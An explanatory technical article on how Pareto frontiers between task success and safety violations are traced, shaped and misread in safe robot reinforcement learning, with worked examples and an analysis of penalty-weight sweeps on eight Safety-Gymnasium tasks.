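# The shape of success-versus-violation Pareto frontiers in safe robot learning studies

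## What is plotted, and how a study traces the curve

Safe robot learning uses machine learning to train robots to finish tasks while staying within limits on things such as collisions, speed and falls. Most of the work uses reinforcement learning, in which the robot tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and learns to act in ways that increase it. The policy is the program that picks the actions, and an episode is one attempt at the task. Finishing the task often conflicts with staying within the limits. Researchers plot this trade-off as a curve called the Pareto frontier, which shows the best task performance achievable at each level of violation.

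A wheeled robot has to cross a cluttered room where the shortest route clips a chair and a table leg. Going around them takes longer, and in some layouts the robot runs out of time. In OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), a set of simulated navigation tasks, robots trained without any safety limit took the short route and often ran into obstacles. A penalty for collisions does not by itself teach a robot to keep its distance. Hao (2026) points out in *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* that this penalty is zero whether the robot clears an obstacle by a millimetre or a metre. If every step also carries a small penalty, the highest-scoring path skims the surface of the obstacle.

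Each point on the plot represents one policy, with task success on the vertical axis and the amount of limit violation on the horizontal axis. A cautious policy sits at the lower left, and a reckless one sits further right and usually higher. Where the frontier between them is steep, a little more violation comes with a large gain in success, and where it is flat, success barely rises. A bend from steep to flat is called a knee.

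### The constrained problem

The usual mathematical frame is the constrained Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of the situations a robot can be in, the actions open to it, the probabilities of what happens next, and a reward for each step. The constrained version adds a second number per step, the cost, which goes up when the robot does something unsafe, and a budget for that cost. Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the technical paper behind Safety Gym, argued for making this the field's standard. They set the problem as

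$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t r_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t c_t\Big] \le d$$

Here π is the policy, r and c are the reward and cost at step t, and d is the cost budget. The return is the total reward over an episode. The goal is to find the policy with the highest average return among those whose average total cost is at most d.

In Safety Gym, the cost is by default 1 for a step with an unsafe interaction and 0 otherwise, so a budget of 25 allows 25 unsafe steps per episode on average. A robot that takes no unsafe steps in three out of four episodes and 100 in the fourth meets that budget exactly. Ray and colleagues mention stricter constraints, such as a cap on the probability that an episode's total cost exceeds some threshold.

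Papers also differ on whether late violations count in full. Ray and colleagues add up the costs without discounting them. *SafeDojo* (2026), which trains a vision-language-action model (a policy that turns camera images and an instruction into robot movements), discounts the costs in its constraint, so later ones count for less. With a common discount factor of 0.99 per step, a contact at step 100 counts about 0.37 times as much as one at the start. A budget of 25 may therefore allow different amounts of violation in different papers.

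Solving the problem exactly for every value of d would give the true frontier. The frontier can never fall as d grows, because a looser budget only adds policies to choose from.

### Three ways to trace it

In practice, a study trains a limited number of policies and so plots a limited number of points. It can produce these points by varying the budget, varying the penalty weight, or adjusting the caution setting of a single policy.

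**Sweeping the budget.** The researchers choose several budgets, say 5, 25 and 100, and train a fresh policy under each. Many training algorithms enforce the budget with a Lagrange multiplier, written λ, which works as a price on violations. The algorithm subtracts λ times the cost from the reward, measures the average cost of the current policy, J, and then adjusts the price:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(J - d)\big)$$

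The step size η controls how fast the multiplier λ changes. *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues, 2025) sets η to 0.035. With a budget of 25, a measured cost of 40 then raises λ by 0.525, while a measured cost of 15 lowers it by 0.35. Ideally, λ settles at a value that keeps the cost close to the budget.

A policy can exceed its cost budget. One method compared in *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) averaged a cost of about 6 against a budget of 1. A sound plot therefore places each point at the cost the policy incurred, regardless of its budget.

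To sweep the penalty weight, researchers choose a value of λ before training, hold it constant, and repeat the run with other values. The robot maximises return minus λ times cost, with no budget. OpenAI explained the difference between a penalty weight and a budget with a self-driving car that earns money per trip and pays a fine per collision. Using a penalty weight means setting the fine and accepting whatever collision rate results, whereas a budget sets the acceptable collision rate and the algorithm adjusts the fine until the car complies.

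Ray and colleagues object to fixed penalty weights because nobody can know in advance which weight will produce which level of safety. If the penalty is too small, the robot learns unsafe behaviour, and if it is too large, the robot may learn nothing. This is a serious problem for an engineer who needs one robot at one safety level, but it matters much less when tracing the whole curve, because no point has to land in a particular place. The points can still bunch up and leave gaps. Spoor and colleagues traced their curves with 25 fixed weights between 0.1 and 10, training ten times with each weight on each of eight tasks, for a total of 2,000 runs.

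**Giving the policy its budget as an input.** The main reason to train one policy that takes the budget as an input is to avoid training a separate policy for each budget. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Constraint-Conditioned Policy Optimization for Versatile Safe Reinforcement Learning*, collect training data at a few budgets and design the policy to respond sensibly to budgets in between. *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the policy a running figure for the cost still to come, which starts each episode at the full budget. After training, the operator can change the budget and plot a point for each setting.

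A policy that takes the limit as an input may barely respond to it. *QuietPaw* (2025), which limits how noisily a four-legged robot may walk, reports that appending the limit to the policy's other inputs often fails to change behaviour much. If the plotted points barely move as the limit changes, the task may offer little to trade, or the network may not have learned to use the input. Training separate policies avoids this ambiguity but adds noise, since two runs with identical settings can give different results.

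### Domination and the empirical frontier

Once the dots are on the page, some of them turn out to be irrelevant. Here are five invented policies for the cluttered room:

| Policy | Average cost | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 10 |
| B | 10 | 18 |
| C | 20 | 16 |
| D | 30 | 22 |
| E | 60 | 23 |

Policy B earns more than C and violates less, so B dominates C. *Scalable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Fairness Guarantees using Lorenz Dominance* (2024) states the general rule that one option dominates another when it is at least as good on every objective and strictly better on at least one. The policies that no other policy dominates form the Pareto front of the set. In this example they are A, B, D and E, and the line through them is the empirical frontier.

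The slope from A to B is 0.8 of return per unit of cost. It drops to 0.2 from B to D and to about 0.03 from D to E. These slopes relate the budget to the penalty weight. With a penalty weight of 1, A has the best score (10, against 8 for B). B scores best at 0.5, D at 0.1, and E at 0.01. The best choice changes from A to B at a weight of exactly 0.8, the slope between them. C does not score best at any weight. B is the best choice for a budget of 25, as it is for any budget from 10 up to just under 30.

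Benchmarks often rank policies by a harsher rule than domination. Ray and colleagues rank every agent that exceeds the budget below every agent that stays within it. With a budget of 25, their rule puts the dominated policy C above D, which is on the frontier. A ranking made at one budget can therefore give very little information about the curve.

Measurement noise aside, an empirical frontier lies on or below the true one. Better training might produce a sixth policy with a return of 20 at a cost of 10, which would remove B from the frontier. The raw points also don't have to rise from left to right. *SafeDojo* notes that collisions can lower success too, because a robot arm that bumps into things can block its own movement, loosen its grip or knock the target away. Such policies are dominated, and the frontier passes above them.

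### What goes on the axes

So far the height of a dot has been return, but many robot studies report a success rate, the share of episodes in which the robot finishes the task. Studies define success differently. In *Lightweight Safe Reinforcement Learning for End-to-End UAV Navigation* (2026), a drone succeeds only if it arrives without any collision, so the success axis already includes safety. In *DiffCVaR* (2026), a collision ends the episode, so successes, collisions and time-outs add up to 100%, and a policy that collides in 30% of episodes can succeed in at most 70%. Hao lets the episode continue after a collision, so a robot arm can hit a pillar and still score a success. Curves from these last two set-ups therefore can't be meaningfully overlaid.

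Studies differ even more in what they plot on the violation axis. A study may report the summed cost, the share of episodes with at least one collision, or the time spent in contact, which *SafeDojo* counts in simulation steps. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) defines a collision rate as collisions per time step and notes that this measure counts a graze the same as a crash. A robot can also lower its rate by taking longer over the task. *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026) adds a score for how deep the worst violation went and finds that policies rank differently by severity than by how often they succeed unsafely.

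How the simulator detects contact can matter as much as the formula. Pham, Luong and Le (2026), in *Successful but Unsafe*, tested agents that follow written directions through simulated buildings. For one agent, 41.7% of successful episodes contained contact according to the simulator's own flag, but only 6.4% did when they inferred contact from the robot failing to move. The second method missed contacts in which the robot kept moving by sliding along the walls.

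An invented example shows what such choices do to the shape of a curve. A robot runs 100 episodes at each of four caution settings:

| Setting | Episodes finished | Episodes with any contact | Mean contact steps per episode | Finished with no contact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very cautious | 50 | 10 | 0.2 | 46 |
| Cautious | 65 | 30 | 0.6 | 48 |
| Bold | 80 | 50 | 3 | 40 |
| Reckless | 95 | 70 | 14 | 28 |

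Plotting completed episodes against episodes with any contact gives a perfectly straight line, with 15 more successes for every 20 extra episodes with contact. The curve has a sharp knee if the same successes are plotted against mean contact steps instead. The first 15 extra successes add 0.4 contact steps per episode, and the last 15 add 11. The robot's behavior is the same in both plots, but the shapes differ because collisions last longer in the bolder settings, and a count of episodes doesn't measure how long contact lasts.

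The curve also depends on the safety measure used in training. *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2023) plotted return against the share of safe episodes. At the same level of safety, policies trained to constrain that share earned higher returns than policies trained on a cumulative measure. A policy trained on one measure and plotted on another can therefore fall below the best achievable curve.

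The last column of the table is the safe success rate, which combines both axes into a single number. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SafeStage*, a set of manipulation tests, define it as the average of S(1 − V), where S is 1 if the robot finishes the task and V is 1 if it breaks the safety condition. They prefer it to the violation rate alone because a policy can keep violations low by rarely acting. *MANIGUARD* (2026), another manipulation benchmark, counts such runs separately as "vacuous-safe". Safe success rate can also rank agents differently than success rate does. In the tests by Pham and colleagues, the agent with the highest success rate, 67.5%, finished the task without a violation in about 29% of episodes, while another agent with 64.6% success did so in 37.7%.

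A single number such as the safe success rate cannot trace a frontier, though, because different trade-offs can produce the same value. Over 100 episodes, a robot that finishes 60 and never touches anything has the same safe success rate as one that finishes 95 but hits something in 35 of them. The separate success and violation rates don't always determine the safe success rate, either. If a paper reports 80% success and violations in 30% of episodes, the safe success rate could be anywhere from 50% to 70%, depending on how many of the violations happened in successful episodes.

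Much of the evidence on frontiers includes no success rate. Studies of constrained reinforcement learning typically measure return and cost, as *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026) observes before proposing to count goals reached, and goals reached safely, instead. Return then has to stand in for success, but it is an imprecise measure. In Safety Gym's navigation tasks, a new goal appears whenever the robot reaches the old one, and the robot also earns reward for getting closer. A higher return may therefore mean more goals reached or more progress toward goals the robot never reached. Ray and colleagues make returns easier to compare by dividing them by what an unconstrained agent earns on the same task, so 0.5 means half the reward of a robot that ignores safety. In the simulated running tasks that Spoor and colleagues use, the robot has to move forward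 as fast as it can without breaking a speed limit. There is no finish line, so the return mostly reflects how fast the robot ran.

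## What theory predicts about slope, curvature and knees

Whether the vertical axis shows success or return, the true frontier never falls as the budget grows, and under fairly mild conditions it is concave, meaning that it never gets steeper from left to right.

### Why the frontier is concave

The frontier can never dip below a straight line joining two of its points, because a robot can choose randomly between the two policies before each episode. Suppose policy A finishes the task in 90% of episodes with an average of 10 violations per episode, and policy B finishes it in 50% with none. If the robot flips a fair coin before each episode to choose between them, it succeeds 70% of the time and averages 5 violations over many episodes. The best success rate at a budget of 5 is therefore at least 70%, and another policy may do better. Biased coins give all the other points on the line between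 A and B.

Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, prove this for return without needing a coin flip at the start. They describe each policy by its occupation measure, a tally of how often the robot takes each action in each situation, with later steps counting for less. Return and cost are both weighted sums over this tally, so averaging the tallies of two policies gives a tally whose return and cost lie halfway between theirs. They then use an older theorem to show that a single policy produces the averaged tally. This policy picks its actions at random, with odds that depend on the situation.

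The coin-flip argument also works if the horizontal axis shows the share of episodes with more than, say, 8 violations, because that share is an average of ones and zeros.

The argument fails for ratios such as violations per successful episode. On this measure, A has 10/0.9, or about 11.1, B has 0, and the coin flip has 5/0.7, or about 7.1. A straight line from B to A would give a success rate of about 0.76 at 7.1, but the coin flip reaches only 0.70. A frontier on these axes can therefore dip below the straight line between two of its points. Collisions per time step have the same problem if a study divides total collisions by total steps and the episodes differ in length.

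### The multiplier is the slope

Write P(d) for the best average return at budget d, and R(π) and C(π) for the average return and cost of a policy π. If π meets the budget, then C(π) − d is zero or negative, so subtracting λ times that amount from R(π) can't lower it. The highest value of R(π) − λ(C(π) − d) over all policies is therefore an upper bound on P(d), whatever the penalty weight λ. The optimal multiplier λ* is the weight that makes this bound as low as possible, and the duality gap is the distance that remains between the bound and P(d). Paternain and colleagues use concavity to prove that the gap is zero, provided that rewards are bounded and at least one policy stays strictly under the budget. Then

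$$P(d) = \max_{\pi}\big[R(\pi) - \lambda^*(C(\pi) - d)\big]$$

Now take some other budget d′ and its best policy. This policy earns P(d′) and costs at most d′, so its score inside the brackets is at least P(d′) − λ*(d′ − d). The maximum can't be lower than that, which gives

$$P(d') \le P(d) + \lambda^*(d' - d)$$

A straight line with slope λ* touches the frontier at d and lies on or above it everywhere else. Where the frontier is smooth, only the tangent does that, so λ* is the frontier's slope at d. Boyd and Vandenberghe derive this for general optimisation problems in *Convex Optimization*, and *Finite-Time Complexity of Online Primal-Dual Natural Actor-Critic Algorithm for Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2021) gives the same inequality for constrained decision processes. At a corner, λ* can be anything between the slopes on the left and right.

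The invented policies for the cluttered room illustrate the inequality. Their frontier ran through A (cost 0, return 10), B (10, 18), D (30, 22) and E (60, 23). If a coin flip can choose between policies, the best option at a budget of 20 is an even mix of B and D, which returns 20, and the multiplier λ is 0.2. By the inequality, loosening the budget to 40 can add at most 4 to the return, and it actually adds 2.3. Tightening the budget to 5 must lower the return by at least 3, and it actually lowers it by 6. An engineer who reads λ off a training log therefore has an upper limit on the gain from a looser budget, but only a lower limit on the loss from a tighter one.

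If the policy with the highest success rate already stays under the budget, the multiplier is zero and the frontier is flat from that budget upward. Violations can't be negative, so no policy can stay strictly below a budget of zero. The theorem's condition therefore fails there, and the frontier may be vertical at that point.

Another exception arises when the designer doesn't know exactly how the world responds to the robot's actions and scores each policy under the least favourable possibility. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example with a positive duality gap. The gap closes when only one possibility remains.

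### What a sweep of penalty weights misses

Maximising return minus λ times cost, with a fixed penalty weight λ, is equivalent to sliding a line of slope λ down the plot from above until it touches a policy. The line can only touch policies on the upper hull, which is the outline of a string pulled tight over the top of the points.

We can add a policy F to the cluttered room, with cost 20 and return 19. No other policy dominates it, and it is the best single policy within a budget of 20. But it lies just under the line from B to D. At a weight of 0.2, F scores 15, while B and D both score 16. B beats F at higher weights, and D beats it at lower ones. A penalty sweep will therefore never find F, although a budget sweep could.

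If randomizing is allowed, this loses little, because an even mix of B and D has the same cost as F and a return of 20. Paternain and colleagues point out that penalty weights and budgets trace the same Pareto front. However, weights can leave gaps in it. At a weight of exactly 0.2, B, D and all their mixtures tie. A slightly higher weight gives B and a slightly lower one gives D, so no points appear between costs of 10 and 30.

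Meanwhile, many weights produce the same corner. Spoor and colleagues space their 25 weights evenly on a logarithmic scale from 0.1 to 10. If a study used those weights in the cluttered room and training worked perfectly, the 14 largest would all produce A, the next 7 would produce B, and the 4 smallest would produce D, so the 25 settings would give only three different points. None would produce E, which needs a weight below about 0.03.

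In problems with finitely many situations and actions and one constraint, the frontier consists of straight pieces that meet at corners. Zadorojniy and Shwartz (2005) study such problems in *Robustness of policies in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*. There is always an optimal policy that takes a fixed action in every situation except one, where it chooses between two actions at random. Changing the odds of that choice gives the optimal policy for a whole range of budgets, with the same multiplier throughout, so the frontier is straight over that range. A real robot has continuous positions and speeds, so there are far more policies and the pieces may be too short to notice. A long straight piece seems likely in a task with only two sensible routes, one short and risky and the other long and safe.

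*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives a small example in which penalty weights produce only extreme policies. A robot must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the rest as possible in a third region, its base. From the base it must move to one of the two regions, and from either of those it can stay or return. The weights reward time in the two regions. If both weights are below 1, the robot does best by returning to base at every chance. If one weight is above 1 and larger than the other, it does best by staying in that region forever. The correct policy chooses at random at every step, which gives each region a third of the time. This policy scores best only when both weights are exactly 1, and then every other policy scores just as well.

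In budget runs on the same example, the multipliers rise and fall around 1, the policy swings between extremes, and only the average over time meets the requirement. In one run, the policy switched roughly 8,000 rounds after a multiplier crossed 1. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues conclude that if such training is stopped at an arbitrary point, the current policy may not be close to optimal. Spoor and colleagues average return and cost over the last 5% of training, which smooths out such swings, but the resulting point may not match any single policy the run produced.

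### Where the knee is

A knee is easy to see in a curve that rises steeply and then goes flat. It is less obvious in most curves, so a definition helps. One option is to draw a chord from the leftmost point of the curve to the rightmost and call the point furthest above the chord the knee. Another is to fix a slope in advance and put the knee where the frontier first becomes flatter than that.

These definitions can identify different knees. In the cluttered room, B is 5.8 above the chord from A to E and D is 5.5 above it, so the chord definition puts the knee at B. A slope threshold of 0.1 return per unit of cost puts it at D. The chord definition's result also depends on where the sweep ends. If the researchers add another reckless policy, with cost 120 and return 24, the chord drops. D is then 8.5 above it and B is 6.8 above it, so the knee moves to D.

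Knees found by eye are worse. Imagine a task where the best success rate is a tenth of the square root of the cost:

| Cost | Success | Slope (success per unit of cost) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 6.25 | 0.25 | 0.02 |
| 25 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.005 |

On a square plot running up to cost 100 and success 1, the curve climbs at more than 45 degrees until cost 25 and at less than 45 degrees after it, so a reader would probably put the knee near 25. If the plot is cropped at cost 25 and success 0.5 and enlarged to fill the square, the curve looks exactly the same, but the apparent knee is at cost 6.25. Drawing the full plot twice as wide as it is high also moves the 45-degree point to 6.25. On a logarithmic cost axis, the curve gets steeper all the way along and has no knee.

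Stretching an axis doesn't affect the chord method, but cutting the range does, and here it also moves the answer from 25 to 6.25. A slope threshold of 0.01 gives 25 on every version of the plot that includes that point. However, someone has to choose the threshold, which means deciding how much extra success justifies one more violation. Choosing a penalty weight is the same decision, and on a smooth concave frontier it leads to the same policy.

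### Why trained policies fall short of the theory

These predictions concern the best possible policies, which training rarely finds, sometimes because it stops too early. If cautious robots take longer to learn, stopping every run after the same number of steps lowers the left end of the curve and makes the curve look steeper than it should.

Training can also get stuck at a local optimum, a policy that no small change improves even though a very different policy would do better. Paternain and colleagues allow for this by assuming that the learning algorithm gets within some margin of the best penalised score, and this margin carries over into their final guarantee. They tested their method on a simulated grid where the robot can reach its goal over a safe bridge or a shorter, unsafe one. The duality gap effectively vanished when an exact shortest-path method found the best policy for each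 multiplier. It shrank more slowly when they replaced that method with a single step of ordinary policy learning.

Averaging over seeds (repeated runs that differ only in their random numbers) can put a point below the frontier even when every run is on it. Suppose the frontier is the square-root curve, and half the seeds end at cost 1 with success 0.1 and the other half at cost 49 with success 0.7. They average to a success rate of 0.4 at cost 25, where the frontier is at 0.5. Spoor and colleagues average over ten seeds and also smooth their curves, which can round off a corner. Reporting only the best seed can put a point above the true frontier if that seed's evaluation was lucky.

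Finally, the network may be unable to represent the best policy. Paternain and colleagues bound the resulting loss by

$$\big(B_0 + \lambda B\big)\,\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

Here B₀ and B are the largest possible reward and cost per step, γ is the discount factor, ε measures how closely the network can approximate an arbitrary policy, and λ is the optimal multiplier for a slightly tighter budget. With B₀ and B at 1, γ at 0.99, ε at 0.01 and λ at 2, the loss is at most 3, on a scale where the highest possible return is 100. The bound grows with λ, so the guarantee is weakest where the frontier is steep. They also concede that many networks output only the mean, and sometimes the variance, of a distribution over actions. Such a network can't represent an even chance of swerving left or right around a pillar.

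Ruling out randomness can greatly reduce reward. The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) gives an example with two states, left and right. Starting on the right earns one point of reward and one of safety. Starting on the left, the robot can stay and earn nothing, or cross over, which earns a point of reward and loses a point of safety. The safety score must average at least zero. Suppose 51% of episodes start on the left and only the first step counts. Always crossing narrowly breaks the safety rule, and never crossing yields an average reward of 0.49. Crossing 96% of the time satisfies the rule and yields 0.98.

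The post also notes that randomness is hard to defend in applications such as autonomous driving, where people want to know why the machine did what it did. For an engineer who has to ship a predictable controller, the relevant frontier is restricted to deterministic policies and need not be concave. Li, Shu and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, likewise say that their convexity result depends on allowing every randomised policy. This restriction may matter less for robots with continuous states, because tiny differences in position can vary a robot's actions much as random choice would.

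### A test for curves that cannot be optimal

The theory provides a simple check on published curves. If success falls when the constraint loosens, the curve is not the true frontier, because the policy from the tighter setting is still allowed. A curve that goes steep, flat and then steep again is not the true frontier either. For example, if a study reports success rates of 0.2, 0.6, 0.62 and 0.9 at costs of 0, 10, 30 and 40, a robot could run the 0.6 policy in a third of its episodes and the 0.9 policy in the rest. It would average a cost of 30 and a success rate of 0.8, so the reported policy at cost 30 is at least 0.18 below the frontier. The check applies to the curve that Spoor and colleagues traced for Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, and to the rise and fall of success on SafeLIBERO, a set of robot-arm tasks.

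The check only works if both axes show averages on linear scales, all the policies face the same task, and the dip is larger than the noise. The steep-flat-steep version also assumes that mixing policies is acceptable. A policy trained for return can achieve the best possible return and still have a poor success rate. In that case, a failed check means that better trade-offs between success and violations exist, even though the training may have worked as intended.

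Passing the check proves very little. Halve every success rate on a concave curve and it is still concave.

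## Twenty-five penalty weights on eight simulated navigation and locomotion tasks

The March 2026 version of the study by Spoor and colleagues has eight curves, one per task, to try these checks on. Each of the 2,000 runs with a fixed penalty weight lasted 35 million simulation steps, and runs with other settings bring the total to 2,480 runs, or about 87 billion steps. The first version, *An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025), covered four of the tasks and gave each fixed-weight run only 10 million steps. On one task, Push, the robots were still improving when training stopped.

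### The eight tasks

All eight tasks come from Safety-Gymnasium, a successor to OpenAI's Safety Gym. Four are navigation tasks, which *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes. In Circle, the robot earns reward for moving along a circle and incurs a cost when it crosses walls that cut off the circle's sides. In Goal, it drives to one target after another. In Button, it touches whichever button is lit, and in Push, it pushes a box to a series of targets. In the last three tasks, costs come from events such as entering marked hazard areas, hitting pillars or disturbing fragile objects. The first version of the study used the simplest robot available, a point-like vehicle that can turn and drive forwards or backwards.

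The other four tasks are about running. Hopper has one leg, Walker2d has two, Half-Cheetah is a flat two-legged runner and Ant has four legs. Each robot earns reward for moving forward and incurs a cost of 1 for every time step above its speed limit. According to Safety-Gymnasium's *Safe Velocity* documentation page, each limit is half the top speed its robot reached after 10 million steps of unconstrained training with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used learning algorithm. *V-OCBF* (2025), a paper on safety filters for robots, lists the limits as 0.74 for Hopper, 2.34 for Walker2d, 2.62 for Ant and 3.21 for Half-Cheetah, in the simulator's units.

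This cost is the same whether the robot moves at 1% over the speed limit or at double the limit, so it doesn't discourage a robot that is already speeding from going faster.

### Why the weight is not simply the slope

In the first version, Spoor and colleagues used ordinary penalty weights and had to pick a separate range for each task, up to 2 for Circle and up to 8 for Button. The weight that brought the average cost to a budget of 25 rose from Circle to Goal to Button, then dropped for Push, which they consider the hardest of the four.

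Part of that variation is just a matter of units. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, point out that multiplying every reward by ten leaves the best policy unchanged but makes the optimal multiplier ten times larger. They proposed a fix that acts on the gradients. A gradient is the direction in which to adjust the network's parameters to raise some quantity fastest, and its length says how fast the quantity would rise. Before applying the weight, they stretch or shrink the cost gradient until it is as long as the reward gradient:

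$$\text{update} \;\propto\; \frac{1}{1+\lambda}\big(g_R - \lambda\,\beta\, g_C\big), \qquad \beta = \frac{\lVert g_R\rVert}{\lVert g_C\rVert}$$

Here g_R is the gradient of return, g_C is the gradient of cost, and β is the rescaling factor. To test the rescaling, Stooke and colleagues trained a robot on a Goal task with the rewards multiplied by 0.1, 1 and 10. The three runs learned very differently without rescaling but were nearly identical with it.

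The March 2026 version uses this rescaling, so a single set of weights can work for all eight tasks. At a weight of 0.1, the reward gradient has 91% of the influence on each update and the cost gradient has 9%. At a weight of 10, the shares are reversed.

The drawback is that the weight no longer equals the slope of the frontier. The penalty per unit of cost is now λβ, and β changes as the policy does. Suppose training has reached a point on a smooth frontier where the slope is 0.2. No small change can improve the trade-off there, so the reward and cost gradients point the same way, and the reward gradient is 0.2 times as long as the cost gradient. This makes β equal to 0.2. With a weight of 0.5, each extra unit of cost adds 0.2 to the reward but only 0.1 to the penalty, so the policy violates more. Further along, where the slope is 0.1, β has also dropped to 0.1 and the penalty is only 0.05,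 so violations keep increasing. A weight above 1 drives the policy toward fewer violations. Only a weight of exactly 1 balances reward and penalty, and it does so at every point on the frontier.

With perfect gradients, then, a sweep of rescaled weights would mostly produce the two ends of the curve. Real training estimates its gradients from noisy samples. The noise makes both estimates longer, which keeps β from falling as far as the slope does, so intermediate weights can settle at intermediate costs. This explanation of the intermediate points is an inference from the formula. In practice, the slopes have to be calculated from the plotted returns and costs. The curve can also dip below its upper hull, because a rescaled weight changes the effective penalty during training and, unlike an ordinary weight, doesn't guarantee a point on the hull.

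### Circle, Button and Goal

Spoor and colleagues single out three shapes, using Circle, Button and Hopper as examples. They describe Circle's curve as steep below a cost of 20 and flat after that, but their Circle results also include returns above 41 at costs between 4 and 10. In the first version, the best returns within a budget of 25 were about 47 and 48. If those are close to the top of the curve, a robot can get around 86% of the maximum return at a cost of 10 or less, and going from 10 to 25 adds less than half a point of return per unit of cost. The knee would then be closer to 10 than to 20, or even below 10.

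The description and the numbers can both be right if they refer to different policies. A curve drawn through fixed-weight policies may climb until 20 even though policies trained with an adjustable multiplier do better at low cost. The empirical frontier takes the best policies from either group, so it would bend earlier. The task layout also suggests that the true frontier starts high. A robot that turns back just before each wall incurs no cost, and Ji and colleagues describe the best permitted path as running along the boundary. The steep part of the measured curve may therefore mostly show how hard it is to learn precise turns.

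Button's curve is nearly straight. In the first version, Spoor and colleagues varied the budget from 10 to 200 and found nearly straight lines on all four navigation tasks. A straight line that rises from left to right is a Pareto frontier, since no point on it dominates another, but it has no knee. Each extra violation adds the same return everywhere along the line, so there is no natural place for an engineer to stop. Spoor and colleagues took the straight lines to mean that the tasks lack a clear Pareto frontier, and weren't sure whether the design of the rewards and costs was responsible.

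Other algorithms show a similar pattern. OmniSafe's benchmark page *On-Policy Algorithms* reports returns and costs for a library of safe-learning methods, each trained for 10 million steps. On Button with the point-like robot, one cautious method averages a return of −1.4 at a cost of 2, another gets 6.9 at a cost of 31, and an unconstrained one gets 32.0 at 124. Return rises by 0.29 per unit of cost between the first two methods and by 0.27 between the second and third, so the three points lie nearly on a line. A method that ends each episode when its cost reaches 25 gets a return of 9.5, somewhat above this line, so the best available curve may bend slightly.

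For Goal, the gradient-updated multiplier, which is the adjustable multiplier λ introduced earlier, gives two useful points. Its policies average a return of 6.62 at a cost of 9.06, and 22.83 at a cost of 25.52. The slope between them is

$$\frac{22.83 - 6.62}{25.52 - 9.06} \approx 0.98$$

Tightening the limit from about 25 unsafe steps per episode to about 9 therefore takes away 71% of the return.

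The loss may not have to be this large. *SB-TRPO* (2025), a paper on strict safety limits, explains that the reward in Goal depends on movement relative to the target. A robot that never moves therefore earns nothing, and with fixed obstacles it should violate nothing either. Staying still in 64.5% of episodes and running the looser policy in the rest would average a cost of 9.06 and a return of 8.1, compared with the trained policy's return of 6.62. The gap of 1.5 could be noise, since the same update rule has a standard deviation of 7 in return on this task in the OmniSafe benchmark.

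The Goal frontier flattens at higher costs. OmniSafe's best unconstrained policy for the point-like robot scores 27.2 at a cost of 45.9, so the slope beyond the second point is about 0.21. The exact value means little because the two studies trained for different lengths of time, but it is far below 0.98. The frontier therefore seems to bend at a cost of around 25, the budget that OmniSafe and many other benchmarks use.

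### Hopper's plateau and Ant's decline

Hopper's curve rises steeply, flattens and then rises steeply again. With the gradient-updated multiplier, the return increases only from 1,682.5 to 1,682.9 as the number of steps per episode in which the robot breaks the speed limit increases from 24.5 to 357.8.

The curve's shape and the concavity argument imply that this isn't the true frontier, and the OmniSafe results suggest how far short it falls. On Hopper, one constrained method has a return of 1,716 at a cost of 7.5, and an unconstrained one has a return of 3,218 at a cost of 882. A robot that used the first policy in 60% of episodes and the second in 40% would average a return of about 2,318 at a cost of 357.8. The policy on the plateau is roughly 635 points below that. The unconstrained result varies a lot between runs, but even if its return were a full standard deviation lower, the mixture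 would still average about 2,050.

Hopper's reward function probably explains this. In the standard version of the task, the robot gets one point for every step it stays upright, plus its forward speed, minus a small penalty for effort. An episode lasts at most 1,000 steps, so a robot that stays upright throughout and moves at exactly the speed limit of 0.74 earns at most about 1,740. Several constrained methods in the OmniSafe benchmark finish between 1,713 and 1,716, and the plateau found by Spoor and colleagues is only slightly lower. The first steep part of the curve thus ends almost exactly at the maximum reward a robot can earn without exceeding the speed limit.

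The policies with a cost of 357.8 are odd, though. If they stay upright for the whole episode, a return of 1,683 implies an average speed of about 0.68, which is below the limit. They would then be speeding in more than a third of their steps without travelling any faster overall. This is possible because a one-legged robot's speed rises and falls with each hop and can cross the limit every time. To earn a much higher return, the robot has to learn a faster way of hopping, and small changes to a slow gait may add violations long before they add speed. The average over ten seeds could also combine slow runs with fast runs that fell over early.

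It is not yet clear whether the plateau also appears with a different learning algorithm. Spoor and colleagues have traced preliminary curves with soft actor-critic, which learns from stored past experience, whereas PPO uses only fresh data. In the first version of their paper, they warned that results could depend on the underlying algorithm.

Ant fails an even simpler check because its return falls when the cost budget is loosened, which never happens on the true frontier. Returns well above the measured curve are also possible. OmniSafe's best constrained policy for Ant earns a return of 3,262 at a cost of 12, and its best unconstrained policy earns 6,027 at a cost of 933. A looser budget should have moved the trained policies' return some way towards 6,027.

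### Which task has the steepest curve?

Return rises by about one point per violation in Goal and by about a thousandth of a point on Hopper's plateau. This difference doesn't show that safety limits reduce performance more in navigation than in running, because the tasks score return differently. Hopper's robot gets a point for each step it stays upright, while a whole episode of Goal yields fewer than 30 points. The violations aren't comparable either. *SB-TRPO* notes that the scale of the costs in Safety-Gymnasium depends on the task.

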